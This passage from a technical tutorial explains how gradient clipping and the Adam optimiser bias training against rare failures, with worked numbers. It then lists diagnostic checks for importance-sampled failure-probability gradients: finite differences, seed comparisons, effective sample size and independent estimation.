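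### Clipping removes the rare signal

Most training code clips gradients, which means limiting their length so that an unusual batch doesn't cause a huge step. When only a few batches contain failures, clipping can shrink the gradients from those batches, which provide the whole training signal.

In the worked example, suppose one batch in 100 contains a failure, and the penalty's gradient in that batch is 100 times its average value. The estimate is unbiased. At the optimum, the task contributes a gradient of +2.2 at every step, and the penalty contributes about −222 once in 100 steps. Clipping changes where training stops:

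| Longest gradient allowed | Final b | P |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.22 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 3.01 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.8 × 10⁻² |

With a limit of 10, the penalty averages only about −0.1 per step, and the finished model fails more than 1,400 times as often.

*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that this kind of bias is unavoidable in general. Without noise, clipping affects only the initial speed of convergence. With noise of standard deviation σ, the points where clipped training settles can be as far as σ from the true ones. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) analyses a quadratic loss with lopsided noise, which is close to the rare-failure case. If an extra gradient of a arrives with probability q, smaller gradients of the opposite sign balance it, and clipping at c affects only the large one, the stopping point shifts by

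q(a − c) / ((1 − q) × curvature)

Averaging the parameters over many steps doesn't help, because the average converges to the same shifted point.

The bias disappears if the noise has an upper limit and the clipping threshold is above it. A lower threshold can still be useful. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping and Additive Noise* (2026) shows that when the noise is bounded and the threshold is large enough relative to it, the average clipped gradient still points downhill. In the example above, the threshold would have to be about 220 to leave the optimum unchanged. That is a hundred times the task's gradient, so it would hardly protect against bad batches. If the proposal puts failures in every batch, the penalty's gradient stays close to its average of −2.2, and an ordinary threshold rarely affects it.

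### Adaptive step sizes

Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, where β₂ is a setting of the optimiser. A rare large gradient raises the average immediately, so the resulting step is smaller than it would otherwise be.

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) constructs a problem on the interval from −1 to 1 in which occasional large gradients move the parameter toward the best point and frequent small ones move it away. Adam scales the large gradients down so much that the parameter converges to 1, the worst point in the interval.

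*Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) tests a random version. For a parameter w between 0 and 1, the loss is 999w²/2 with probability 1/500 and −w otherwise, so the best value is about 0.5. With β₂ = 0.99 and no momentum, Adam failed to converge because its steps on the rare gradients are too small to offset the ordinary ones. At w = 0.5, the rare gradient is about 500, but Adam divides it by an average that already includes it, so the step is only about 10 times the learning rate. If the next rare gradient arrives 500 steps later, the ordinary gradients will have moved w in the other direction by more than 40 times the learning rate.

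In the same work, two modified versions converged. One adds a growing constant to the denominator. The other, Delayed Adam, divides by the running average from the previous step, so a rare gradient no longer reduces its own step, which can then be very large.

Ordinary Adam can also work with suitable settings. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) notes that the problem in the earlier counterexample is chosen after Adam's settings are fixed. If the problem is fixed first, a large enough β₂, with the momentum setting β₁ below √β₂, brings Adam close to a stationary point, and the remaining distance grows with the variance of the gradients. The paper suggests raising β₂ when Adam performs badly. A later version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), adds that for any fixed pair of settings with β₁ below √β₂, Adam still fails on a version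 of the counterexample with enough separate loss terms.

Training tends to make failures rarer, so the problem gets harder as training proceeds. With plain batches of 1,000 in the running example, a failure initially turns up about once in 32 steps, well within the 1,000-step memory of β₂ = 0.999. When P has fallen to 10⁻⁷, a failure turns up only once in 10,000 steps. Raising β₂ therefore only postpones the problem unless a proposal keeps failures common in the batches.

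### Tests before the full run

The first check is to run the complete training code on a problem with a known answer. For the running example it should give P = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, a log-gradient of 4.23 for μ, and a final threshold of 4.22 in the worked optimisation. Wrong values often identify the mistake:

| Log-gradient for μ (correct value 4.23) | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software differentiates only the indicator, or moves the draws along with μ |
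| 4.0 | The software also differentiates the density of a proposal that moves with μ |
| 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | The code returns the gradient of P instead of log P |
| −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | The code counts passes as failures |
| 3.4 | Gaussian smoothing with a bandwidth of 0.5 |

A trainer can repeat the test inside the real model by adding an artificial failure with a known probability, such as one that occurs when an extra normally distributed input exceeds 4. If the proposal search never finds this failure, it could miss natural ones too.

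The second check compares the gradient with a finite difference, which a trainer gets by moving the parameters slightly forward and back along a direction and re-estimating P at each point. A network has too many parameters to test one at a time, so the trainer can pick a few directions and compare the slope along each. If one direction is the estimated gradient itself, the comparison needs fresh draws, because the noise in an estimate makes the slope along its own direction look steeper.

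Both sides of the finite difference should use the same random draws (common random numbers). *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (2022) notes that with independent draws, the variance grows as 1/δ² as the shift δ shrinks. With common draws, Au and Cao give a variance proportional to 1/(Nδ) for typical problems and a bias proportional to δ². They warn that many spurious results have come from not knowing about this variance. *Stochastic Programming with Probability* shows that without assumptions about the margin, the best guaranteed bound on the variance still grows as 1/δ², even with common draws.

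In the running example, 100,000 draws from N(4, 1) give these errors for dP/db:

| Shift δ | Sampling error, common draws | Sampling error, independent draws | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 3.5% | 11% | 0.03% |

The check fails if the two slopes differ by more than their combined error and the gap persists when δ is halved. If the estimated gradient is off by a similar factor in every direction, likely causes are a wrong bandwidth, a wrong penalty weight or a missing division by P. If it is wrong in only some directions, a missed failure mode or a parameter left out of the differentiation is more likely.

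The third check repeats the gradient estimate with new random seeds, including new seeds for any search or Markov chain that builds the proposal. If the results vary much more than expected from the standard error within a batch, the samples are correlated or the weights are heavy-tailed, and the trainer needs independent chains or a broader proposal. If one seed gives a much larger P than the others, its samples may include a failure mode that is missing from the other runs. The remedy is to add those failures to the proposal rather than discard the result as an outlier.

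Comparing gradients from different seeds also shows how noisy their direction is. If two independent gradients in a large network have a cosine similarity of 0.5, each is typically about 45 degrees from the mean gradient over all seeds. A similarity near zero means that the update is mostly noise, and the trainer should use more draws, smaller steps or fewer trainable parameters. Agreement between seeds does not rule out a bias that all of them share.

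### Checks during and after the run

During training, the trainer should record the effective sample size of the failing draws, (Σw)² / Σw², and the largest weight as a share of the total. With 1,000 draws from N(4, 1) in the running example, the effective size is about 180 and no draw can have much more than 1% of the total weight. After the failure region turns by 30 degrees, the true effective size is about 3. If the effective size falls well below its starting value, or one draw has more than about a tenth of the total weight, the trainer should stop updating the model and refit the proposal. Good values are weaker evidence that the proposal fits, because failures it never draws have no weights.

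For smoothed gradients, the next check is the half-bandwidth comparison from the smoothing procedure. If the gradient changes by more than the new sampling error, the bandwidth is still too wide. A smaller change is inconclusive if that error is large. Repeating the last part of training with half the bandwidth and measuring P again also helps, because a 19% gradient error in the worked example leads to a 16-fold difference in P. In that example, reducing τ from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the final P from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, a clear sign that the first bandwidth was too wide.

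The trainer should then freeze the model and build a new proposal from a broad starting distribution, because a refit that starts from the old proposal tends to find the same failures again. Beh and Morio suggest drawing a pilot sample from an equal mixture of the original distribution and all the intermediate proposals that an adaptive search passes through. In their test on histograms, every cell received at least 129 of 2,000 such draws, including one cell with a probability of about 10⁻¹². If the new proposal gives a clearly higher P than the old one, the old proposal was stale or incomplete. The trainer should then combine the two proposals, return to a model saved before the estimates diverged, and refresh the proposal more often.

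The final check is to estimate P with a different method, on samples not used in training. Plain sampling is the simplest choice when P is large enough. In the worked example, 100,000 plain draws contain about 1 failure on average if training used the exact gradient and about 20 if it used τ = 0.5. For the model with a missed mode of probability 10⁻⁵, about 300,000 plain draws give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a million draws contain none, P is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, which is too loose a bound to verify a target of 10⁻⁹. For such targets the trainer needs a second rare-event method that searches for failures differently, such as splitting if training used a fitted proposal.

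If the independent estimate is much higher than the training estimate, more steps on the same objective are unlikely to help. The trainer should examine the failures behind the difference, add them to the proposal or replace the estimator, and resume training. The next test needs new samples and, ideally, a different method, because the old test has influenced the model.
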